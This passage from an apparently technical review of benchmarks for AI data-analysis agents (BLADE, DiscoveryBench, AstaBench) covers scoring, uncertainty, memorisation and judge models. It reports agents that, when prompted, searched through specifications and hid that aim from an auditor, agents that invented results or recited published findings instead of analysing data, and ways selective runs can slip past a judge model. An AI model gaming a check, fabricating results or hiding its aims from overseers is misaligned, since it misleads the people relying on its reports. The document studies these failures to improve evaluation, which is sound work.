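The shared design did not reduce the spread, largely because some teams did not follow it exactly. The spread fell only when the teams also received clean data. Some DiscoveryBench tasks provide prepared tables, and others provide raw data that the model has to clean. A single right answer is easier to justify for the prepared tables. With raw data, a low score could mean that the model made a mistake or cleaned the data in a different but reasonable way.

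Replication, unlike reanalysis, tests a claim on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Only 151 of the claims (55%) replicated with a statistically significant result in the original pattern. That is a reason to be careful about calling published findings "validated", as Majumder and colleagues do. But a gold hypothesis that fails to replicate can still be a correct answer, because DiscoveryBench's questions are only about what the supplied data support.

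The 74% figure gives a rough idea of how much these disagreements could affect the score. If a model were as good as the analysts in Aczel and colleagues' project, and the DiscoveryBench questions were equally open to different analyses, the model would reach the published conclusion about three times in four. If it got 0 for the relationship in the other cases, its average HMS could be at most about 74, even with perfect contexts and variables.

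The best agents that Majumder and colleagues tested scored about 25, and defensible analyses that reached a different conclusion probably explain only a small part of their shortfall. The rest must have other causes, such as mistakes, missing detail or methods too simple for the task. The problem becomes more serious as models improve, because the difference between a model that scores 65 and one that scores 70 might depend on which one's habits are closer to those of the original researchers.

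A benchmark builder could reduce the problem by having several analysts answer each question before fixing the gold hypothesis. If they disagreed, the builder could specify the controls and the sample in the question, or accept every conclusion that a sound analysis supports. The claims Aczel and colleagues studied would be a good starting point. The 34 claims on which everyone agreed could each have one answer, and a benchmark could score the other 66 against the range of conclusions the analysts reached. But five analysts are too few to rule out disagreement. If one analyst in ten would dispute a claim, there is still a 59% chance that five chosen at random would all agree with it.

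### How the DiscoveryBench paper describes BLADE

Majumder and colleagues do not mention BLADE in the 2024 preprint. In the conference version, they describe it as a multiple-choice task about verifying complex hypotheses, in which each step allows only a small set of operations, such as selecting, mapping and grouping.

This description fits only BLADE's 188 multiple-choice questions, not its main task, in which a model writes its own analysis. BLADE uses the small set of operations only to label the steps of submitted code, so the set doesn't limit what the model can write.

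Of the two benchmarks, DiscoveryBench still gives models more freedom in their choice of method, because it has no list of approved techniques. For a question about invasive plants in Catalonia, for example, the ideal workflow includes phylogenetic regression, which accounts for the shared ancestry of related species. A model that reached the same conclusion with a different method could also get full marks.

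In a table of features, Majumder and colleagues credit both DiscoveryBench and BLADE with requiring domain knowledge and scientific hypotheses, but only DiscoveryBench with "hypothesis discovery". This is fair in that BLADE gives the model a research question and never scores what it finds. The contrast is smaller for the many DiscoveryBench questions that already specify the variables and context, leaving only the relationship to find. Models in BLADE also have to search, because they choose their own control variables, but they are searching for a way to test a hypothesis rather than for the hypothesis itself.

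Both kinds of scoring could be applied to the same run. If a run's decisions matched the experts' reference set but its conclusion differed from the gold hypothesis, an expert could check whether the model had misread its results or found a second defensible answer. Runs with the right conclusion but few matching decisions would also be worth checking, since the model may have used a sound method that the experts had missed or made a lucky guess.

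## Judging whether an analysis is sound without a list of accepted choices

BLADE gives no credit for sound choices that its experts did not list, and DiscoveryBench gives little or none for sound analyses that reach an unexpected conclusion. In another approach, researchers let many agents analyse the same data, discard the unsound analyses, and study how much the remaining results differ. This requires neither a list of accepted choices nor a correct conclusion to compare against.

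In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used this approach to test whether agents could reproduce the disagreement seen in many-analysts studies. Their experiment shows how far a soundness check can replace a reference set, although they were not building a benchmark.

### An experiment with 4,946 runs

The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The first dataset was the one for the soccer question. The second came from a randomised trial of AI assistance in programming, and the hypothesis was that developers take longer over coding tasks when they are allowed to use AI. The third came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, and the hypothesis was that people who watch more national TV news show a closer link between the ideology they identify with and the policies they support.

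The agents ran on four models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. Each agent had up to an hour in a Python session. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand, but the agent chose how to clean the data, which covariates to include and which statistical model to fit. It then reported an estimate with its uncertainty and stated whether the data supported the hypothesis. Inconclusive results counted as no support.

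They also varied the prompt to create five personas:

- The **neutral** agent was asked for a rigorous, transparent analysis.
- The **sceptical** agent was also told to suspect that the hypothesis was false.
- The **positive** agent was told to assume that it was true, and that the result was for a manuscript.
- The **confirmation-seeking** agent was told to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour and present that as the main result.
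- The **strongly confirmation-seeking** agent was also told to hide this aim in its report and to maximise the evidence by any means.

A judge model, called the auditor, then read the full transcript of each run, including the code, its output and the final report. It scored the run from 0 to 10 on several criteria. The paper reports 13 criteria, but the printed prompt defines 12. The criteria include whether the analysis targets the right estimand, whether its standard errors suit the study design, and whether the conclusion follows from the estimate.

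None of the criteria requires a particular method. One is whether the methods suit the data and the question, so a logistic regression and a Poisson regression could both get full marks. A run passed if the auditor found no more than minor issues and the report contained every required result. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The table shows the percentage that failed.

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
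|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

The auditor clearly detected some of the selective analysis, since it failed more than twice as many confirmation-seeking runs as neutral ones. Failed runs were also more likely to involve searching through specifications and overstating findings. But the auditor may have seen the instruction to search for support, because a full transcript would normally include the prompt. A journal reviewer who received only the report and the code would not see that instruction.

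### What the audit let through

Among the runs that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still depended heavily on the persona. It differed between the sceptical and the strongly confirmation-seeking agents by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming question. The 66 may come from a single model, because Bertran and colleagues also report that the largest difference was 47 points after averaging over the models.

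Telling an agent what to believe had much less effect than telling it to seek confirmation. For the soccer and programming questions, the sceptical and positive agents produced p-values much like those of the neutral agents, while the confirmation-seeking agents produced lower ones. Discarding the failed runs narrowed this gap but did not close it, though the paper gives no single figure for the reduction.

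A soundness check can miss selective analysis because each reported analysis may be acceptable on its own. If an agent tries 20 independent specifications on data with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a significant result, the chance that at least one is significant is 64%. Specifications fitted to the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the agent can still pick a favourable result and defend every choice behind it.

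The auditor can detect a search within one run but not a search across runs. If 30% of a model's sound runs support a hypothesis, someone who makes ten runs has a 97% chance of getting at least one that does. That person can submit a supportive run, whose transcript contains nothing suspicious, and delete the other nine. A check of single analyses therefore needs to be combined with a record of every run and its result.

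In another experiment, agents' estimates still varied after peer criticism. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about a stock market fund, using trading data from 2015 to 2024. Two other agents reviewed each report, and the original agent then revised it. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the interquartile range of the estimates changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis.

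The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80–99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to the number of shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If a benchmark used agreement between agents as evidence of soundness, this copying would have raised their scores.

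### What a fixed estimand removes

The trading volume question also shows why Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand. Agents that measured volume in dollars found it rose about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it fell about 4.6%. Both can be right, because dollar volume also depends on share price. The interquartile range of the estimates was 10.69 percentage points across all agents, but no more than 0.25 among agents that used the same measure.

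Two agents that fit the same model can appear to disagree if they report different quantities. Suppose referees show a red card in 40 of 10,000 pairings with lighter-skinned players and in 52 of 10,000 with darker-skinned players. One agent might report an odds ratio of 1.30 and another a difference of 0.12 percentage points. For the soccer question, Bertran and colleagues avoided this problem by asking every agent for an adjusted difference in the probability of a red card.

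Analyses can still differ when the estimand is fixed. The agents chose their own covariates, so "adjusted" could mean adjusted for position in one run and for position, club and league in another. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, fixing the most influential choice barely reduced the spread of results for the question about market efficiency.

The drawback is that the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can work out what to estimate. Deciding this is a large part of the soccer question, which the human teams interpreted in at least four ways. An agent that made a good case for a different quantity would lose marks for not following the specification. A separate task could test this ability by asking the model to state and defend an estimand before it sees the data.

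Agents' estimates vary less when more of the analysis is specified in advance. In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The resulting estimates clustered around the team's own. This suggests that the choices the team left undocumented made little difference in that analysis, but it doesn't show whether the team's specification was good.

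### Decisions that fall outside the categories

Researchers who judge analyses without a list still need categories for recording what each agent did, so that they can explain why results differ. In the agent study, two of the three authors each used language models to draw up a codebook of decisions for every dataset, then merged their codebooks.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined how much that codebook missed. It used 207 soccer analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the study, along with the files that sorted the model's decisions into 21 categories. Of 1,120 recorded items, 33% had no category.

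Their own method builds the categories from the code. A language model marks each piece of code that makes an analysis decision and links it to any sentence in the report that describes it. It then groups equivalent decisions into options, and options into forks, which are sets of alternatives that answer the same question. Two options belong to the same fork if one analyst couldn't sensibly do both in one script. For example, averaging the two skin-tone ratings is an alternative to using only the first, but not to controlling for position, since an analyst could do both.

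Balaji and colleagues excluded three of the agents' analyses, added those of 19 human teams, and found 777 options across 317 decision points, or forks. Of the forks that the analyses reached most often, 60% had no counterpart in the earlier codebook. Most of the 317 forks appeared in only a few analyses. Repeating the grouping on identical input gave between 281 and 317 forks, so the exact number means little. The common forks were much more stable. All 40 that more than ten analyses reached in one build appeared again in an independent build.

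Some of these decisions seem to matter for the conclusion. Balaji and colleagues fitted a model that predicts from an agent's choices whether it will declare the soccer hypothesis supported. The method for computing standard errors, which BLADE ignores, contributed more to the prediction than any other choice. This evidence is only correlational, because agents that chose one method may have differed in other ways. The model also explained just 29% of the variation in verdicts on held-out data.

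They also criticise passing or failing whole runs. An agent may handle missing ratings well and choose good covariates but then compute the wrong standard errors. Failing the whole run discards the sound choices, while judging each option separately would keep them and show which mistakes recur. This would make the audit more like BLADE, except that the options come from the models' own work and a reviewer can judge them afterwards.

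Open-ended runs may miss good methods. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, report that agents capture much of the analytical variation among human researchers. But all 150 agents in the stock market experiment estimated change by fitting a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in the study it was modelled on had used a measure of relative change. Gao and Xiao point out that the agents' instructions may have favoured a trend line. Whatever the cause, adding more agents of the same kind would probably not have produced analyses using relative change.

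### Screening the options before seeing the estimates

Gao and Xiao concluded from their experiment that many agents mostly rediscover the same choices. They therefore designed agentic multiverse analysis, a procedure that starts from a published paper with its data and code, lists the choices once, and screens them before anyone knows what results they produce.

1. One agent reproduces the published estimate.
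2. Another lists the decisions in the analysis and the options for each, tying every option to a variable or file in the paper's materials.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also chooses the method for calculating p-values.
4. A fourth writes a program that runs a grid of 100 to 250 combinations, built mainly from the valid options.
5. A fifth checks the program, and nobody reads the results until its author has fixed every serious error.

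The ratings follow Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions for a reasonable specification. For ten papers from a management journal, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The final grids contained 1,755 specifications.

The order matters because an agent that has seen the estimates could reject an option for giving an inconvenient result. This can still happen, because the published estimate is already known and some choices come later. One of the ten papers studied a policy that began on a single date, and the agents compared its effect with the effects at false dates. At the code check, the reviewing agent's objections led to false dates further from the real date, because the periods around the nearer ones included the real date. That was a good reason, but the change also lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.035.

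The results show that a single answer key can hide flaws in the published analysis. For one paper, 95% of the specifications agreed with the direction of the published finding, but only 3% were also statistically significant. The policy had been assigned to whole areas, but the paper calculated its standard errors as if smaller units were independent. Correcting this raised the p-value of the paper's own analysis from below 0.001 to 0.150. If DiscoveryBench used this finding as a gold hypothesis, a model that made the correction and reported no significant relationship could score 0.

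Counting specifications can also make a conclusion look better supported than it is. In another paper, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment began. Every option had passed the screening, and the agents found the fault only when they tested the estimates. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these cases do not show how common either problem is.

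### How the methods compare with a reference set

| | Reference set (BLADE) | Audit of whole runs (Bertran and colleagues) | Options screened in advance (Gao and Xiao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Experts' time for each new dataset | A judge model reads every run | $28 to $96 per paper |
| A sound method nobody foresaw | Earns no credit | Can pass | Is missing from the grid |
| A persuasive report | Has little effect, because the score uses variables and code | Can influence the verdict | Has little effect on the ratings, which come before the results |
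| Whose views decide | A panel of analysts | One judge model | The model that rates the options |

A reference set is expensive to build, but the experts don't have to return each time someone tests a new model. An audit doesn't need experts to list options for each new dataset, but the judge model has to read a long transcript for every run. Recording the decisions adds to the cost. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 on 223 analyses of one question, not including the human experts who would be needed to check the judge.

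A persuasive report poses the greatest risk when the judge sees nothing else. Balaji and colleagues estimate that the agents' reports mentioned only about 64% of the decisions in their code, and the human teams' reports about 53%. Early in the agent study, some agents that could not open the data files still wrote confident reports with invented results, so Bertran and colleagues gave the auditor the full transcript.

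A judge can miss errors even when it sees the transcript. In fewer than 1% of runs, an agent's conclusion about whether the hypothesis was supported contradicted the direction of its own estimate, and the judge did not consistently notice. A program that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis corrected these cases. A benchmark should use a program for checks like this and use the judge only where no program can decide.

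Two authors reviewed a sample of the audited runs and found no major disagreements that would change the conclusions, but they report no rate of agreement. This is weaker evidence of the auditor's reliability than the accuracy figures for BLADE's judge, although judging a whole analysis is much harder than deciding whether two variables mean the same thing. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the paper describes as distinct from the analysts' models, but it is one of the four. The runs in which it was the analyst failed least often. It may be the best analyst of the four, since many of the Qwen failures were truncated reports or misidentified variables, but it may also be biased toward its own way of analyzing data. Auditing the same runs with a model from another company would help to separate these explanations.

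Gao and Xiao made such a comparison by repeating their whole procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in place of the Claude models. The two versions gave the same rating to 221 of the 334 options that both listed (66%) and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Agreement was higher on statistical technique (74%) than on what to measure and in whom (60%). BLADE's panel of generalists may have a similar weakness.

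The disagreements greatly changed the results. For one paper, the Claude models required a significance test based on the random assignment of the treatment, and none of the 180 specifications passed. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred another established method, which is also defensible, and 38% passed. For a second paper, the disagreement came from an omission. GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed controlling for a trend that the first version had included in every specification, and support rose from 10% to 46%. A panel of several models could reveal both kinds of disagreement, but it would need a rule for handling them, as BLADE's analysts did.

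Some checks depend less on anyone's opinion of a method. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, propose making reasonable changes to the data or the analysis to test whether an agent can tell signal from noise. For the soccer question, one could shuffle the skin-tone ratings among the players, which removes any real association with red cards. An agent that still reported an association in most runs would have reached that result through selective analysis or error. The test would catch an agent that tries analyses until one gives a significant result, but not one that controls for a player's goals, because that choice causes no bias once the ratings are random.

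## What models have scored, and what the scores show

When BLADE and DiscoveryBench appeared in 2024, no model came near a full score on either. All the models tested then now have successors, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show in detail which parts of an analysis were hard for the models.

### BLADE in 2024

Gu and colleagues tested nine language models in the one-turn setting and also ran five of them as agents. The table gives overall F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

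| Model | One turn | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9 (42.6 to 44.9) | 43.1 (41.4 to 44.8) |
| GPT-4o | 41.7 (40.2 to 43.2) | 44.8 (43.0 to 46.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.1 (39.6 to 42.5) | 40.1 (38.3 to 41.5) |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 40.1 (38.0 to 42.1) | 40.8 (38.2 to 42.9) |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.3 (34.7 to 37.8) | – |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 33.9 (32.2 to 35.4) | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.5 (28.7 to 32.2) | 37.2 (34.7 to 39.7) |
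| Llama 3 8B | 29.6 (27.7 to 31.5) | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 16.8 (15.2 to 18.5) | – |

The best agent scored only 0.9 points more than the best one-turn model, which never saw the results of its code. Exploring the data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 6.7 points and GPT-4o's by 3.1, but changed the other three models' scores by a point or less. A model can apparently work out much of what earns credit on BLADE from the question and the column descriptions. Gu and colleagues report that the agents consistently had higher coverage than the one-turn models. The F1 scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro still fell slightly, so both must have lost some precision.

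The models were reasonably good at naming conceptual variables, perhaps because many of them can be guessed from the question and the columns. They did worse on transformations, where precision stayed below 60% and coverage@10 below 27%, and on statistical models, where precision stayed below 35% and coverage@10 below 13%.

The 13% coverage for statistical models has a denominator of at most ten. Where the denominator is ten, 13% means that ten runs together found an average of 1.3 distinct accepted models. A language model that fitted the same accepted regression every time would score 10%, only slightly less. With precision close to 35%, three or four of the ten runs would match the reference set, but nearly all of them would match the same entry.

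Coverage of transformations is measured against the whole list, which averages about 20 entries per dataset, so 27% coverage means five or six transformations. That is low for ten attempts, although a short analysis has few steps to cover a long list.

Because BLADE's runs are separate, they can't show whether a model with low coverage can produce only one method or could produce others but usually defaults to the same one. The outputs do suggest that the models' analyses were often simple. In a random sample, Gu and colleagues found mostly basic analyses that matched the obvious decisions and few others. GPT-3.5 often fitted a model with one independent variable and no controls. For the question about beauty and teaching evaluations, GPT-4 failed to compute the share of students who had filled in the evaluation, and models often used only one of the two columns needed to compute it. GPT-4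 also sometimes added redundant variables, such as the relative size of two monkey groups when the sizes used to compute it were already included.

Models lost some points because their code did not work. GPT-4o produced a working analysis with at least one transformation in 96% of its runs, compared with 73% for Mixtral-8x22B and 65% for DeepSeek-Coder. One of DeepSeek-Coder's soccer analyses looked plausible but used a column, "RefCountry", that is not in the table. In the one-turn setting, Mixtral's F1 was only 1.6 points below GPT-4o's despite its many failures, so its working analyses may have been about as good as GPT-4o's.

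Gu and colleagues also compared models' BLADE scores with their scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. Models that scored higher on HumanEval tended to do better on BLADE, but the relationship was weaker for coverage than for precision. Gu and colleagues suggest that models trained to get one solution right may not learn to produce several different ones.

### The multiple-choice scores

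The best general models did well on BLADE's multiple-choice questions, while the two models specialised in code did poorly. These scores mostly reflect questions about transformations, which make up 168 of the 188. A model could get all 20 questions about conceptual variables wrong and still score 89%.

The 20 questions about conceptual variables are too few to give a precise separate score. A model that got 16 right would have an accuracy of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 92%. Guessing can also raise the score, because a question may have only one wrong option, and a random choice is then right half the time.

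A model can score high on the multiple-choice questions and still have low coverage in the main task. Thinking of a suitable transformation unprompted is much harder than recognising that an average of two skin-tone ratings measures a player's skin tone better than the player's height does.

### DiscoveryBench in two versions

Majumder and colleagues reported different scores for the same models in the 2024 preprint of *DiscoveryBench* and the 2025 conference version. The table shows the average hypothesis match score (HMS) on the real tasks, with the preprint's figure first in each cell.

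| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4 (preview) | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess without data | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.7 → 4.7 | 11.5 → 11.5 |
| All code written at once | 15.5 → 20.9 | 16.3 → 19.3 | 12.1 → 18.9 |
| Agent that alternates reasoning and code (ReAct) | 15.4 → 24.4 | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.5 → 18.4 |
| DataVoyager, with a planner, coder, analyst and critic | 15.4 → 20.8 | 13.9 → 20.4 | 11.5 → 11.6 |

The best score rose from 16.3 to 24.4, and the best set-up changed from GPT-4 writing all its code at once to GPT-4o working as an agent. Both versions also give a headline figure of 25%, but it is not comparable with the results in the table because that set-up received its own score between attempts.

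The change of formula may explain part of the increase. But the scores for guessing are unchanged to one decimal place, which would be surprising if Majumder and colleagues had rescored all the answers. They may have kept the old scores for the guesses, in which case the conference version compares guesses scored with the old formula to analyses scored with the new one.

The text of the conference version also does not fully match its table. It still describes Llama-3 as performing similarly with and without data, although two of its three scores with data are now about seven points higher than when it guesses without data. The scores by field are the same as in the preprint, at 0% for biology, 7% for engineering, 23% for sociology and 25% for economics. They may be out of date, because they are for the best agent without feedback, whose overall score rose by eight points.

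The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The agents did best on common methods such as correlation and worst on specialised ones such as spatial analysis and ecological modelling. They found a missing relationship more easily than a missing variable or context, and they scored lower on tasks with longer published workflows. When Majumder and colleagues gave DataVoyager extra background for the archaeology tasks, its score with GPT-4 rose from 9.9 to 25.4, so lack of subject knowledge was a large part of the difficulty on those tasks.

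On the synthetic tasks, where disputes over published findings play no part, the best score without feedback was 14.1.

### Guessing without the data

To measure how much models had memorised from published papers, Majumder and colleagues had each model guess the answer from the question and a description of the dataset, without seeing the data. In the preprint, Llama-3 scored 11.5 when guessing and between 11.5 and 13.5 when it could analyse the data.

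A model can average about 12 on DiscoveryBench without doing any data analysis, so such a score is not evidence that it can analyse data. Llama-3's results in the preprint give little sign that access to the data helped it.

The comparison doesn't show that Llama-3 remembered the papers. Many questions give the context and variables, so the model only has to guess the relationship. If a model gets the context and variables right on every task, gives a correct but vague relationship on a quarter of them, and gets the relationship wrong on the rest, it averages 12.5, because each vague answer scores 50. General knowledge about education or income could be enough to reach that score.

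Comparing the average scores also doesn't show that Llama-3 ignored the data when it had them. Two sets of answers can have the same average but succeed on different tasks. Llama-3 might guess broad relationships correctly without data, and with data solve some harder tasks but lose points on others through faulty code. Comparing the two scores on each task would show whether this happened.

GPT-4o scored 0.0 because it did not guess, so its score is even less informative about memory. It may have memorized as many of the published findings as Llama-3. Subtracting each model's guessing score from its score with data would therefore be misleading. By the preprint's scores, GPT-4o would appear to gain 15.5 points from writing code and Llama-3 only 0.6, but the difference is partly because Llama-3 guessed when GPT-4o did not.

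A fairer test would require every model to give its best guess, and a stronger test would alter the data so that the published answer is no longer correct. In the task about college degrees, for example, the benchmark builder could swap the labels for men and women. A model that analysed the data would report a larger effect for men, while one that relied on memory or general expectations would still report a larger effect for women.

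### Newer models

The most useful later results for DiscoveryBench come from *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 11 scientific research benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems. The suite is run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), where several of DiscoveryBench's creators work. DiscoveryBench is the only benchmark in the suite's Data Analysis category and contributes 239 test tasks. Agents can run Python in a notebook, and a judge model grades their answers.

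The highest Data Analysis score on AstaBench was 34%, about ten percentage points above the best result without feedback in the conference version of DiscoveryBench. The difference is not a reliable measure of progress because the newer agents had a different set-up and AstaBench uses slightly modified versions of some of its source datasets.

The choice of agent sometimes mattered as much as the model. Bragg and colleagues found that their version of DataVoyager did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while ReAct agents, which use a simple loop of reasoning and code, generally improved. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for this common kind of loop, which would make it less adaptable to other ways of working. A score can therefore drop after a change of model because the new model fits poorly with the agent's software.

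Ai2's *AstaBench update* (30 April 2026) added six newer models, all run as ReAct agents: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six in Data Analysis. The best Data Analysis runs cost $0.18 to $0.44 per problem, far less than the best runs on complete research projects.

Top scores rose substantially in coding and in complete research projects, but Ai2 describes the gain in Data Analysis as moderate. Models' choice of analysis may be harder to improve than their coding, or DiscoveryBench's scoring may keep scores low, because an agent loses points for leaving out a coefficient or reaching a different defensible conclusion. Experts could check which explanation is right by reading a sample of GPT-5.5's low-scoring answers and counting how many come from sound analyses.

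AstaBench does not include BLADE, so its leaderboard doesn't show how these newer models would score on BLADE. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) offers a hint from a different benchmark. It tested 15 models on 527 tasks with real data and 6,000 synthetic ones. The more advanced models were better at finding the relevant variables but still struggled to choose suitable procedures, model how variables relate and draw valid conclusions. Gu and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024 between naming variables and specifying models. The two benchmarks differ in tasks and scoring, so these results can't replace running the newer models on BLADE.

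### How uncertain the scores are

BLADE's confidence intervals are narrow because they reflect only the differences between runs on the same 12 datasets. The interval of 43.0 to 46.3 for GPT-4o as an agent indicates how much its score might change in another run on the same questions.

GPT-4o could score differently on another 12 datasets, which adds uncertainty to any estimate of how well it analyses data in general. If its F1 varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the average would be 12/√12 = 3.5. The 95% interval would then run from about 37 to 52, more than four times as wide as the published one. The real variation between datasets could be smaller or larger.

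Comparisons between models can be more precise, because both models answer the same questions and some datasets are hard for all models. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets, the average difference has a margin of error of about 3 points. GPT-4o's 1.7-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the agent setting could then be due to chance, but Claude's 13.4-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo in the one-turn setting would be too large for that.

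The 12 datasets are not a random sample of research questions, though even that calculation treats them as one. Five of them share a statistics textbook as a source, and three involve non-human primates.

DiscoveryBench has more tasks, but its score tables have no confidence intervals. Because HMS runs from 0 to 100, a rough upper limit on the margin of error can still be calculated. Scores vary most when every task gets either 0 or 100, and in that case an average of 15 over 239 tasks has a margin of about 4.5 points either way. In the preprint, the difference between Llama-3's score for guessing (11.5) and its best score with data (13.5) could easily be due to chance, although a task-by-task comparison might be more precise.

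That margin assumes the tasks are independent, but the 239 test tasks are based on only 144 hypotheses, and several hypotheses may come from one paper. A model that happens to suit one paper's data could therefore score higher on many tasks at once. If there were effectively 144 independent tasks, the margin would grow to nearly 6 points.

The top score on any leaderboard also tends to be too high, because the highest of many scores has probably been raised by chance. If ten equally good agents each have a score that varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above their true level.

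### Models that already know the answer

DiscoveryBench and BLADE both use published research, which may be in models' training data. A model that has memorised a study's conclusion can use it directly in DiscoveryBench, but in BLADE it benefits only from having memorised how someone analysed the data.

A model could plausibly have memorized analyses of the eight BLADE datasets that have a textbook among their sources, since textbooks often include the code and the reasons for choosing the variables. A model might reproduce a textbook's analysis of the chimpanzee data without being able to choose a sound analysis for a new study of chimpanzees.

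Models can legitimately draw on the literature, since human analysts also learn from textbooks, and good analysis includes using earlier research to choose control variables. But a high score on famous data may not carry over to data that nobody has analysed before.

In pilot runs of an experiment by Bertran and colleagues that used the soccer data, some agents repeated the published findings of Silberzahn and colleagues from memory instead of analysing the data. Others made up results. The researchers noticed because they checked the full transcripts, which neither benchmark's scoring requires.

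Bertran and colleagues also chose datasets that differed in how likely they were to be in the training data. The soccer study was the most likely. The survey and the recent trial of AI assistance in programming were both unlikely to be there, and for the trial they also reversed the direction of the hypothesis. The soccer question supplies a quarter of BLADE's accepted decisions, so the riskiest of these three datasets also has the most influence on BLADE's weights.

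DiscoveryBench includes gold hypotheses taken from published papers and others that Majumder and colleagues derived themselves. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups would be useful and would need no new tasks. If the model does much better on the published hypotheses, memorization is a possible reason. The groups may also differ in difficulty, so a benchmark builder would need to compare tasks with similar methods and workflow lengths.

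The risk grows with each new generation of models. Both benchmarks have been public since 2024, so a model trained later may have seen their tasks as well as the original papers. Bragg and colleagues plan to base new problems on research published after the models' training cutoffs, which would reduce the risk only until newer models train on that research too.

### A different judge can change the score

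Ai2 replaced the judge models for two other parts of AstaBench because the models' providers had withdrawn them. The new judge for complete research projects was notably stricter and more reliably penalised invented results and placeholder code. Scores for long answers to scientific questions were comparable to the old ones. Ai2 rescored the earlier agents to keep the leaderboard consistent.

A stricter judge could also lower scores on BLADE or DiscoveryBench. It might reject a vague match between two conceptual variables, or give 0 for a relationship that the old judge had graded as correct but too general.

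Judges may also favour some models. GPT-4o was both BLADE's judge and its best agent, with a lead of only 1.7 points. Ai2 gives a similar warning about scores on complete research projects, where Claude Opus 4.7 came first and the judge was also a Claude model, but neither case proves bias.

### What a human analyst would score

The results tables for BLADE and DiscoveryBench include only language models. GPT-4o scored 44.8 out of 100 on BLADE, but without a human score under the same rules, readers can't tell how far that is from an expert's score.

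Gu and colleagues already have much of what they would need for a human baseline. They could remove one analyst's contributions from the reference set, then score that analyst's original decisions with the same matching procedure. The analyst's precision would be directly comparable with a model's. For coverage, the fairest comparison with ten model runs would be a group of ten analysts. The project had only 11 analysts, so removing ten would leave almost no reference set, and a full test would need new people.

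For DiscoveryBench, a builder could give the questions and data to researchers who had not read the papers. These researchers might score lower than expected. If they reached the gold conclusion on 74% of tasks, the rate in the reanalysis project by Aczel and colleagues, gave enough detail on half of those, and had an average variable F1 of 0.8, their average HMS would be 0.74 × 75 × 0.8, or about 44.

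That figure is only an illustration, but how good the 34% on AstaBench is depends on what skilled people would score. If they scored 44, the best agent would already be fairly close to them, and much of its remaining gap to 100 would come from the scoring method. The agent would still be far behind them if they scored 90.

### Checking a reported score

A reader who comes across a new score on either benchmark can check the following points:

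- Which version of the tasks and the formula does it use? For DiscoveryBench, scores for the same model and set-up differ by up to nine points between the preprint and the conference version.
- Which judge model graded the answers, and did the same judge grade the models in the comparison?
- Did the model work in one turn or as an agent, and did it receive its score between attempts?
- For BLADE, what are precision and coverage for each kind of decision?
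- For DiscoveryBench, how does the same model score when it has to guess without the data?
- Does the confidence interval allow for a different choice of datasets or papers, or only for repeated runs?
- Was the model trained after the source papers, or the benchmark itself, became public?
- Has a human analyst been scored under the same rules?

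## Using the scores to train models

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with higher scores become more likely. It works best where a program can easily check each output, such as the answer to a math problem or code that must pass a set of tests. No program can establish whether a research judgment, such as controlling for a player's position, is sensible. A match score is an attractive substitute for such a check because experts make their judgments once and a computer can then apply them to thousands of runs.

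In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several runs at the same task, and the training program compares each run's score with the group's average. Training then makes runs above the average more likely and runs below it less likely. For example, if four runs get hypothesis match scores (HMS) of 100, 100, 0 and 0, the average is 50, so training reinforces the first two and discourages the others. If all the runs get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task, which would happen often on a hard benchmark. With eight runs per task, a model with a 10% chance of scoring above zero on each run would get all zeros 43% of the time.

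### Telling an agent its score

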